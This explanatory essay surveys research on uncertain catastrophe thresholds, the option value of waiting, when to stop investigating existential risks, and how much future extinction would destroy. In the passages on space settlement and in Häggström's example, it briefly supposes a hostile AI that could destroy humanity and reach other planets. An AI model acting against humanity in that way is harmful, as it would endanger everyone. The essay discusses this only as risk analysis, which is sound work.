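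Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, a ball drawn at the end decided the threshold. A student in another room, who did not know the purpose, had distributed 52 balls among the 13 amounts in any way they liked. The three types of group contributed €121.2, €101.4 and €83.0 on average, respectively.

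All the groups that knew the threshold reached it. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially harmful, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. There were only ten groups of each kind, and the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once they controlled for the groups' first proposals and first-round contributions. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other experiments have also had mixed results.

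First-round contributions mattered a great deal when the threshold was uncertain. One group with unknown odds contributed €6 in that round and only €26 in the whole game, while another started with €14 and reached €118. Afterwards, 40% of players facing unknown odds said they had contributed less than they planned because others had contributed little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Early contributions were a better sign of what a group would do than its proposals, probably because they cost money.

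In this game the loss also shrinks as players contribute, because they can lose only what they have left. With known odds, the group's best total contribution was €100, which left a 54% chance of catastrophe. Guaranteeing safety would have cost the players all the money they were trying to protect. In the poker-chip game, by contrast, the loss stayed the same however much the players spent.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

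Scientists hope to detect signs that a threshold is near, such as a system taking longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Such a warning would reach countries that had already spent years not cooperating. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this situation with 240 people at an Australian university. They played the same ten-round game in dollars, with the threshold either known to be $120 or equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

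The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with an unknown one. It was 38% after the vague warning and 61% after the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise in the chance of success from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, though again there were only ten groups in each condition.

Groups that received no warning did much better than those in the poker-chip game, but mainly because their range of possible thresholds started at zero. Any contribution gave them some chance of safety, whereas the first 100 poker chips gave none.

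After the precise warning, a group could rule out catastrophe by contributing $132, or $22 each. Most groups contributed about $120, or $20 each, which left a 50% chance of catastrophe. Each player could then expect to take home $11, compared with a certain $18 if everyone had paid the extra $2. But if the other five paid $22 and one player paid only $20, that player could expect $18.50 instead of $18. So even a precise warning leaves each player a small incentive to contribute less, and if everyone does, catastrophe becomes much more likely.

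The range from $108 to $132 extends 10% either side of its midpoint, as does the range from 135 to 165 chips, at which every group in the 2014 experiment failed. So no single percentage of uncertainty separates success from failure in every game. Real warnings may also be false, or may come only when the threshold is so close that avoiding it is very expensive or impossible. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest relying less on fear of the threshold and more on penalties that countries control, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

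### Paying to find out

Groups may be able to reduce the uncertainty themselves. In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), pairs of players contributed towards a shared bonus, with a threshold that was equally likely to be low or high. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time with no further information, and 39% when each player could privately buy a signal about the threshold that was right 90% of the time. The success rate was 50% when players could also see whether their partner had bought a signal, seemingly because buying one showed that a player was serious about cooperating. However, the players were trying to earn a bonus rather than avoid a catastrophe, and Stangenberg and Xu mention another experiment in which buying information had negative effects when players were trying to avoid a catastrophe.

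*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which individuals copy the strategies of those who do better. Cheap information about the threshold made groups more successful, but expensive information made them less successful. In the model, information is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing, however large the loss. Someone without the information can always contribute anyway, so the most it can save them is a wasted contribution. If the information is valuable to the whole group, leaving each member to buy it may therefore produce too little of it.

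### Fishers, students and governments

Most of these players were students or other people at a university, and had no experience of managing a shared danger. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish and earned money for each fish they caught. In some groups, a climate event could make the stock recover much more slowly whenever it fell below 28 fish. The chance of the event in each round was either 50% or an unknown figure between 10% and 90%.

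The fishers caught less when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down. Rocha and colleagues conclude that telling people about uncertainty may be more useful than locating thresholds precisely. But these fishers knew where the threshold was and were uncertain only about whether the event would happen, so their success does not contradict Barrett's theory about unknown thresholds. They could also talk throughout and respond to what the others had caught, as governments can.

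Governments also differ in wealth, in what they would lose and in how much they have already contributed, whereas the players in the poker-chip game were all equal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game with a known threshold in which the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players who were still rich kept paying less, and groups were much more likely to succeed if everyone could announce their intended contributions. So inequality can make cooperation difficult even when everyone knows the threshold.

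The losses in these experiments were also small and limited. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did not know whether they would lose €10 or €20, but they knew they could not lose more, and they went home with money even after a "catastrophe". People may respond differently to a loss with no known upper limit, or to the possibility of human extinction. The theory predicts that a large enough loss would make countries cooperate even if they did not know the threshold, but an experiment with losses of at most €20 cannot test this.

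## The Hells Canyon dam and new technologies: how long to wait and investigate

A society can often wait and learn more before deciding whether to take an irreversible step. In the early 1970s, economists worked out what waiting is worth, partly because of a dispute about a dam in Hells Canyon.

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. A power company completed the last of three dams there in 1967. By then, four other utilities had jointly proposed another dam downstream, and two public bodies had proposed rival plans. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, recounts how the dispute reached the Supreme Court. In 1967 the court told the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to consider whether the public would be better off with no new dam.

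John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified when the commission reopened the case. In a 1958 book on river development, he and a co-author had treated the beauty of wilderness as outside economics. By 1967 he had come to see the loss of a canyon as an economic loss like any other, except that nobody could reverse it. A society that preserved the canyon could still dam it later.

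Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, turned this idea into a calculation. They could not price everything the canyon offered, such as rare material for scientific research, so they asked how much the canyon would have to be worth for preservation to be the better choice.

The benefit of a dam is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power, and this saving shrinks as new power stations become more efficient. Allowing for technical progress lowered the dam's gross benefits by only about 5% to 11%, but it roughly halved the net benefits. The dam was then worth $13.8 million at an interest rate of 9%. The benefits of the canyon, however, would grow as more people with more money wanted to visit wild places. In one central case, demand for visits grew by 10% a year at first and the value of each visit by 5%. The canyon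 then had to provide $80,122 of benefits in the first year to match the dam, or $147,422 on the assumptions least favourable to the canyon. Fishing and hunting there were already worth about $895,000 a year.

A conventional comparison would have favoured the dam, which seemed to be worth $2.9 million a year. Most of the difference comes from growth in the canyon's benefits. If they had stayed at $895,000 a year for ever, they would have been worth about $9.9 million at 9% interest, less than the dam. So the conclusion depends on the forecast that demand for wilderness would keep growing, although the exact growth rate hardly matters.

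Fisher and colleagues concluded that the utilities should build the dam "immediately, if at all", because its advantage over preserving the canyon could only shrink. More generally, they concluded that a society should sometimes hold back from an irreversible project that would be worth having today, if people would soon want to undo the project. They assumed that nobody learns anything new, so the reason for holding back comes entirely from trends that people already expect. Congress ruled out the dam in 1975.

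### What waiting is worth

Two years later, Arrow and Fisher (1974) added learning to the theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They complained at the outset that studies of pollution had treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that if a society may learn more about the consequences of an irreversible step, it has an additional reason to postpone it. The French economist Claude Henry published the same result in the same year. The result holds even for someone who has no special dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

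The extra value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value. Economists often say "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that, unlike this one, depends on disliking risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a step brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well, but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The loss is again equally likely to be 9 or 99, an average of 54. The expected value of taking the step now is

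0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 54 = −1.75.

Refusing scores 0, so a society that has to decide now should refuse. If it can learn the size of the loss first, it will find that the step is worth one of two amounts:

0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, or 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.

It will take the step only if the loss is 9. There is a 50% chance of that, so learning is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Waiting is worthwhile if its total cost, including the research and the delay in receiving the benefit, is less than 0.25.

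In this example, waiting allows the society to take a step it would otherwise have refused. Waiting can also lead it to refuse a step that looks worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.5% instead of 5%, the step is worth 0.175 on average, and a society that ignored the possibility of learning would take it. But the step is worth 0.85 if the loss is 9 and −0.5 if it is 99. A society that finds out first, and refuses in the bad case, gets 0.425 on average, so learning is again worth 0.25.

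When people can learn by waiting, taking an irreversible step immediately must therefore be better than waiting as well as better than refusing. Suppose that learning the size of the loss reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. The society should then take the step immediately only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.2%, compared with about 1.8% when it could not learn. If the chance is between 1.2% and 8%, it should investigate first. Above 8%, it should refuse without investigating, because even if it learned that the loss was only 9, the step would not be valuable enough to justify the research.

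### When waiting does not help

The OECD lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If people could undo a step, they could take it now and reverse it if they got bad news. If they would learn nothing relevant by waiting, they would only delay the benefit.

The source of the information matters too. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a canyon, since people can learn how much they value wilderness without flooding any of it, but they may have to use a new technology to learn what it does.

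Suppose that the only way to learn the size of the loss is a small trial. The trial brings a benefit of 0.1 and has a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe. If it goes well, it reveals the size of the loss, while the full step remains as dangerous as before. With possible losses of 9 and 99, the trial is worth

0.995 × (0.1 + 0.25) − 0.005 × 54 = 0.08,

so the society should run it. If the larger loss is 999 instead of 99, the average loss is 504 and the trial is worth −2.17. Learning the same thing safely would be worth 0.25 in both cases. So when people must run the risk in order to learn about it, the size of the loss can decide whether they should try to learn at all.

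The dam was an all-or-nothing choice. When people choose how much of something to do, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit, the prospect of learning can lead them to do more or less of it. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, analyses someone who makes two decisions and receives information between them. The prospect of information makes the first decision more cautious if the information would be worth less after a bold decision than after a cautious one. Flooding a canyon is an extreme example, because information about the canyon's value is useless once the canyon is under water.

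With emissions, by contrast, the prospect of learning can be a reason to emit *more*. Suppose that, without further information, low emissions today are worth 10 and high emissions 9.5. Information would add 2 after low emissions but 3 after high emissions, because people who have emitted more have more need to know how serious the damage is. The totals are then 12 and 12.5, so high emissions become the better choice. Whether the prospect of learning favours higher or lower emissions depends on the form of people's preferences, and De Lara notes that the best-known test for this, published by Larry Epstein in 1980, is hard to connect with ordinary assumptions about what people want. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some conclusions about option value need changing when the amount of development can vary.

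The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that precaution can be irreversible too. Money spent on equipment with only one use cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. De Lara cites several economists who found that such costs can weaken the case for early environmental protection.

Suppose a defence costs 2, has no other use and would remove the 5% chance of catastrophe in the first example. It would prevent an average loss of 2.7, so building it now gains 0.7. If the catastrophe cannot happen in the meantime, a society that waits to learn the size of the loss would build the defence only against a loss of 99, and would gain 1.475 on average. Option value is then a reason to delay the *precaution*. But if two of the five percentage points of risk fall within the waiting period, waiting gains only 0.485, so the society should build the defence immediately.

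### The black hole challenge

Christian Munthe, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, thinks that existential risks create a special difficulty for any theory of when to stop investigating. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) starts from the fact that people never know everything relevant to a decision, so they have to choose between deciding anyway and spending time and money to learn more. Learning more adds to the price of precaution, which includes the cost of the research, any risks it creates and the benefits people miss while they wait. For example, a new crop might reduce the need for pesticides but have unknown effects on wild plants and animals. While scientists study those effects, farmers keep using more pesticide than they might need with the new crop.

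Institutions usually deal with this problem by adopting a rule. A drug regulator, for example, demands a certain standard of evidence and then decides. Nobody can prove that the standard is exactly right, but at some point deciding matters more than becoming a little more certain.

Munthe argues that this reasoning seems to fail when the possible harm is "ultimate", meaning that it would destroy everything or nearly everything of value. Reaching a decision never seems more important than making sure that this will not happen, so another year of research always seems worthwhile. Munthe finds "no rationally justifiable end" to the effort, which would consume all of society's resources.

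The physicists at Los Alamos faced a version of this problem when they studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. As the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), they judged this very unlikely in their report but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The Manhattan Project had already tested the bomb, in July 1945.

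### Häggström's replies

Munthe first raised the issue in 2015 on his blog, Philosophical Comment, where he asked why people who worry about existential risk do not all go to mass. He argued that if the mere possibility of an enormous harm justifies large sacrifices, they should find Pascal's wager equally convincing. Häggström replied in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), and Munthe's paper answers three of Häggström's points.

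Häggström began with the old objection to the wager, that there are many possible gods. Munthe answered that people can also imagine countless ways for the world to end, so the argument from existential risk either supports no particular action or supports spending everything on the first danger that comes to mind. By the latter reasoning, people should also walk into the first church they pass and stay there praying.

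This answer seems too quick if the losses are finite. A society can then prioritize the dangers that are most likely and easiest to reduce, as Rendall argued about climate change. But this only helps it divide a budget among the dangers, not decide how large the budget should be.

Häggström also argued that existential risks have much better evidence behind them than religious doctrines do. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of the book, describes the related point that an unknown probability need not be low. Munthe replied that someone still has to decide how much evidence a danger needs before it deserves attention. That depends on how much effort people should put into clarifying dangers, which was the original question. It would also be strange to ignore a danger because it is uncertain when the whole argument for studying it was how terrible it would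 be.

Häggström's 2025 paper still does not say exactly how small a chance of catastrophe must be before it can be dismissed. He thinks a chance of 10⁻³⁰ that a new AI model would end civilisation is hardly worth worrying about. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, and he would give this figure "very serious weight" but not let it settle the matter.

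Häggström's last reply was that he and others who worry about existential risk want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe doubted this, because Nick Bostrom had called for the prevention of existential risk to be a "global priority". Even if they do want only that, they need to explain how their moderation fits with their argument. In a Swedish review of the book, Bergström (2016) noticed the same tension. Häggström seemed to accept that humanity should spend nearly everything it has on preventing extinction, but also resisted this conclusion.

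Debunking Denialism describes an example Häggström used. A US president learns of a one-in-a-million chance that someone in Germany will set off a doomsday weapon, and can prevent this only by killing everyone in the country. If 10¹⁶ people would live in the future without such a catastrophe, as Bostrom estimated, the attack saves ten billion lives on average, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Häggström would not attack, because he thinks some acts are wrong however many lives they are expected to save. This is a good reason not to attack, but it is not a reason to limit harmless research.

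### Two ways to stop investigating

Munthe wants to take existential risks seriously without sacrificing everything else to reduce them. In earlier work, he considered a rule that gives extra weight to avoiding larger harms, but that rule would make the problem worse. He prefers a theory in which the acceptable sacrifice for precaution depends on whether a "good enough" option is available.

Suppose society has ten options for a new technology, numbered O0 to O9. O0 is to use it immediately, and O9 is never to use it. The options in between involve increasing amounts of research before a decision. If O5 is good enough, given everything at stake, then less research would be irresponsible and more would cost too much. Society should carry out O5 and then decide with the information it has, even though further research would provide more.

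The same idea explains some ordinary judgements about medicine. Doctors should not wait very long before trying a new treatment for a serious disease if no treatment exists, but they can wait for better evidence if a decent one already does.

It is hard to say what makes an option good enough. The standard might be a compromise between the options available in each situation, but Munthe gives two cases in which this gives the wrong answer. If people already live for 300 years and a risky technology might extend this to 400 or 500, the present situation is more than good enough, and almost no additional risk seems worth taking. If the possible lifespans are 30, 40 and 50 years, no option is good enough. A compromise also fails for existential risks, because the possible harm is so large that the "compromise" would again be to spend everything.

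Munthe therefore favours an absolute standard. Society should not, for instance, close its public services or give up on clean drinking water to prepare for an escape to other stars. This is surely right, but he admits he has not worked out what the standard is.

Munthe's other solution, a practical one, is to fix exit points for investigations in advance. For example, a government could fund a study for five years and commit itself to making a decision at the end. People are reluctant to start large projects without a clear plan, and once they have started they tend to find reasons to carry on. Without exit points, the prospect of an endless investigation may therefore stop them from studying existential risks at all, while investigations of lesser dangers continue for too long.

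The date may be somewhat arbitrary, because its purpose is to make people act sensibly, and a reasonable date will do that about as well as a perfect one. Munthe finds this solution slightly more promising than the theoretical one. However, a government still needs some idea of what the investigation is worth to set a reasonable date.

### A limit on the value of investigation

Munthe follows Häggström in distinguishing two kinds of existential risk. Some exist whatever people do, such as the risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Others arise only because people do something that would otherwise be valuable, such as introducing a new technology. In many cases of this second kind, people can choose not to do the thing that creates the risk.

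This limits how much they should spend on research. Refusing scores 0, and the best result of an investigation is that people find the step safe, or find a way to make it safe, and receive the benefit B. All the research together is therefore worth at most B, however large the possible loss is. In the first example, learning the size of the loss was worth 0.25 when the larger loss was 99. If that loss were 99 billion, learning would still be worth 0.25, because a society that learns the loss would be that large refuses the step and loses nothing more.

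Real studies are sometimes wrong, and their mistakes matter more when the possible loss is larger. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the smaller loss is 9. If a study wrongly reports the smaller loss, the society takes a step worth −4 when the larger loss is 99, −49 when it is 999, and −499 when it is 9,999. The table shows how much studies of different reliability are worth, with invented costs.

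| Chance that the study is right | Cost of the study | Worth if the larger loss is 99 | Worth if it is 999 | Worth if it is 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.0003 |

If the larger loss is 99, the best choice is the study that is right 99% of the time. If the larger loss is 999, only the most reliable study is worth doing. So Munthe is right that a worse possible harm can call for more thorough research. But if the larger loss is 9,999, none is worth doing, and the society should refuse the step without investigating. If the loss were infinite, no study that could be wrong would have any value. For a step that people can refuse, a large enough loss is therefore a reason to stop investigating and give up the benefit.

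The limit holds only if refusal is possible and reasonably safe. Munthe notes that people may not know the consequences of *not* using a technology either. If the technology might prevent some other catastrophe, B could be enormous, and a limit of B would be little help. One country's refusal may also achieve nothing if others go ahead.

For threats like asteroids, the limit does not exist at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a strike that would cause a loss L, and that spending x on research and defences divides this chance by 1 + x. The total expected cost is

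0.01 × L / (1 + x) + x,

which is lowest when 1 + x = √(0.01 × L). If L is 10,000, the society should spend 9. If L is a million, it should spend 99. The right amount is finite for every finite loss, but it keeps rising as the loss rises. If the society has only 50 to spend on everything, a loss of about 260,000 is enough to take it all. Munthe's own example of a project that could swallow all of humanity's resources, moving to other stars in case a meteorite destroys life on Earth, is a response to a threat of this kind.

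## Human extinction: how much future would be lost

How much a society should spend on asteroid defences depends on how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for a very long time. The second war would prevent all of those future lives.

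With eight billion people alive, the first war kills about 7.9 billion and the second kills 80 million more. But the second also prevents every future life. If 10¹⁶ people would otherwise have lived, the second war prevents more than a million lives for each person the first war kills. Rendall cites a similar estimate, on which killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse". On Parfit's view, almost all of the loss from extinction is the lost value of the future.

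The comparison can affect which policy is better. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of the war that kills 99% of people, and another carries a 5% chance of the war that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the first policy is worse, with 792 million expected deaths against 400 million. If humanity would recover from the first war, and 10¹⁶ people would live in the future unless it went extinct, the second policy is far worse, because its expected loss is 500 trillion lives.

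Most people do not share Parfit's view at first. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British participants about a similar comparison, in which the smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought that the second difference was greater. The figure was 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every way. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from whether people think about the future and what they imagine it would be like.

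People may also change their minds about the size of the loss without changing their priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. It fell to 9.5% among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. We would expect such a fall from the break-even formula. But when participants weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other causes, the priority they gave it was about the same in both groups.

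### Bostrom's estimates

Nick Bostrom's most cautious estimate of humanity's future is 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He assumes that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and that each lives about a century. If people also settle the part of the universe they can reach, the estimate rises to about 10³² lives. If most future minds run on computers powered by the stars, it rises to about 10⁵².

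The larger estimates require technologies that nobody has built, and the largest also requires digital minds to matter as much as human beings. All three assume that an additional happy life makes the world better and that the future would be good on the whole. Parfit himself only leaned towards believing the second assumption, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

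Even if only 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the smallest estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. Bostrom bases his Maxipok rule on arithmetic like this.

Other estimates are far lower. Rendall also mentions Richard Posner's "very conservative" 2004 estimate that extinction would cost $600 trillion. At that cost, Nordhaus's $10 trillion asteroid defence would be worth buying if the chance of a strike were above about one in 60. If the loss were a million times larger, a chance of one in 60 million would be enough.

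The loss also depends on whether extra lives keep their value when many people live at once. Parfit examined the view that the value happy lives can add is limited within any one period but unlimited across periods. On this view, a billion years of life on Earth would keep most of its value, while most of the 10⁵² lives might add very little, because so many people would live at the same time.

Parfit found that the view has an absurd consequence if the badness of suffering has no limit. He imagined a vast population in which nearly everyone is very happy but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. If they all live in the same century, the suffering outweighs the limited value of the happiness and the outcome is very bad, but if the same people live in different centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit could not believe that the dates alone made such a difference.

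### When something else might destroy the future anyway

Bostrom's figures describe what humanity could achieve if nothing destroyed it first. The expected loss from any one catastrophe is smaller, because a different catastrophe might have destroyed the same future later.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, studies this with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human life has the same value v, the background risk r is the same in every century, and every existential catastrophe is extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If it gains the value of a century only by surviving it, the expected value of the future is

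v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a background risk of 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. With a risk of 1%, it is worth 99v.

This greatly changes the break-even probability. Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 0.1v but might cause extinction immediately. If r is 20%, the loss is 4v, and the technology is worth using if the chance of catastrophe is below 2.4%. If r is 1%, society is safer and so has more to lose, and the limit falls to 0.1%.

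The model has a more surprising result for efforts to *reduce* the background risk. Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which add up to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

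f × r × v/r = fv.

The background risk has dropped out of the result.

| Background risk per century | Value of the future | Value of halving this century's risk | Value of cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.5v | v |

Halving a 20% risk of extinction removes twenty times as many percentage points as halving a 1% risk. But each point removed from the higher risk is worth only a twentieth as much, because humanity would probably not survive for long afterwards.

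In Thorstad's model, a very high existential risk is not a strong reason to work on reducing it, although people who think the risk is that high usually believe it is. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life in the model. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth a hundredth of a life. The same cut is worth 2,000 lives by Bostrom's way of counting, if this century's risk, r, is 20% and 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake.

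The two answers differ because humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach 10¹⁶ lives at Bostrom's rate. Even if the background risk were only 0.01% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in 10⁴³⁴. In this model, the future is worth ten million centuries only if the risk is about one in ten million per century.

### A better future, or a safer one

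Future centuries may be more valuable than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, considers two such futures. In one, the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so the tenth century is worth 10v. In the other, it grows with the square of time, so the tenth century is worth 100v. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

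| Background risk per century | Constant value | Value grows with time | Value grows with time squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth makes survival more valuable, but most of the extra value lies in distant centuries that a society with a 20% background risk will almost certainly not reach. So faster growth makes the background risk matter more.

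Permanent precautions are also worth very little compared with Bostrom's estimates. If r is 20%, cutting the risk in *every* century is worth about 0.56v for a 10% cut and 45v for a 90% cut.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. Suppose the background risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls to a much lower level s for good. Humanity's future after the dangerous period is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

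fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the extra value people can expect during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. The results below use an r of 20% and an f of a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
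|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

With a constant risk of 20%, the same cut is worth 0.1v. If the danger lasts only two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01%, the cut is worth 1,600 times as much. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is again worth only about 0.1v in every row.

*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and has a 64% chance of getting there, so precautions are well worth the effort. The other has to survive a whole year and almost certainly will not, whatever they do today, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

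If the danger is temporary, a high risk today can be a reason to do more. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v if that risk is 20%, but only about 2v if it is 2%. The loss from immediate extinction also depends on the risk expected in later centuries. It is 4v if the 20% risk would have lasted for ever, but about 641v if the risk would have fallen to 0.1% after two centuries.

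### Why the danger might pass

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Many people think it is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by learning to act as one. *High risk, low reward* objects that this would not be nearly enough. A country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it joined a world government, so unity might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000.

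Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason to expect greater safety. As people become richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the risks that people fear most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also has society spending the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

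Another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, describes two ways the danger might pass in *X-risk agnosticism*, and finds them plausible enough to take seriously. People might spread so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach them all, or a safely designed AI might become much better at preventing catastrophes than anyone is at causing them. *High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the argument about AI, so it casts doubt on only some of the possible reasons for believing in a time of perils.

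A constant risk of extinction is implausible if the population keeps spreading. Suppose humanity has ten settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of dying out in any century, and survivors can always resettle the others. The chance that all ten die out in the same century is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. At that risk, the future is worth about ten million centuries, the figure in Bostrom's smallest estimate.

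But the settlements might not be independent. Ord points out that war, disease or tyranny could spread between planets, and that a hostile AI would probably reach all of them. If a shared danger has a 0.1% chance of destroying every settlement each century, the future is worth less than 1,000v, however many settlements there are.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that some groups would cut off contact on purpose, and that only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Commenters objected that small settlements would be fragile, and that an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could probably reach other planets too. Another commenter worried that any settlement might invent something that destroys them all. If each of a million settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per century, the chance of at least one such invention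 would be about 63% every century. Spreading out makes humanity much safer from local disasters, but it might increase the danger from anything that can reach everyone.

### What survival reveals about the risk

Even if the risk is constant, people's estimates of it should fall as humanity survives, because they do not know what the risk is and survival is evidence that it is low. Suppose they think the background risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century, so their average estimate is about 10%. If humanity survives ten more centuries, they should be about 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, and their average estimate should fall to about 2%.

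The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% and 999v if it is 0.1%, so its expected value is about 500v. Putting the average risk of 10% into the formula instead gives only about 9v. If a *new* danger is equally likely to cause extinction in either case, the expected loss if it does so is about 500v.

The value of cutting the existing risk by a given fraction does not rise in the same way. It is fv whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, so it is still fv on average. The cut removes much more risk in the 20% case, but humanity also has much less future to lose in that case.

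The risk might also decline gradually rather than suddenly. A commenter on one of Chappell's essays pointed out that if the risk in the Nth century is roughly 1/N, the expected length of the future is infinite. This seems to offer a way to reach Bostrom's numbers without assuming an implausibly low risk at any particular time.

However, the sum grows very slowly. If the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). The expected value of the next ten million centuries is then only about 58v. If the value of each century also grows in proportion to time, the total is about 40 million v. So a slow decline in risk makes the future enormously valuable only if later centuries are also much better than this one.

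### How much credence is enough?

The essay with that comment criticized Thorstad, who had concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell (2025) argued in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that "probably false" is not enough to rule out high stakes. Even if someone is 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake, a 1% credence in a vast future makes the *expected* stakes high, unless some other possibility cancels them out.

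The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the background risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160,000v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% forever. Someone who thinks the safe future is only 1% likely, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 1,600v, almost all of it from that 1%.

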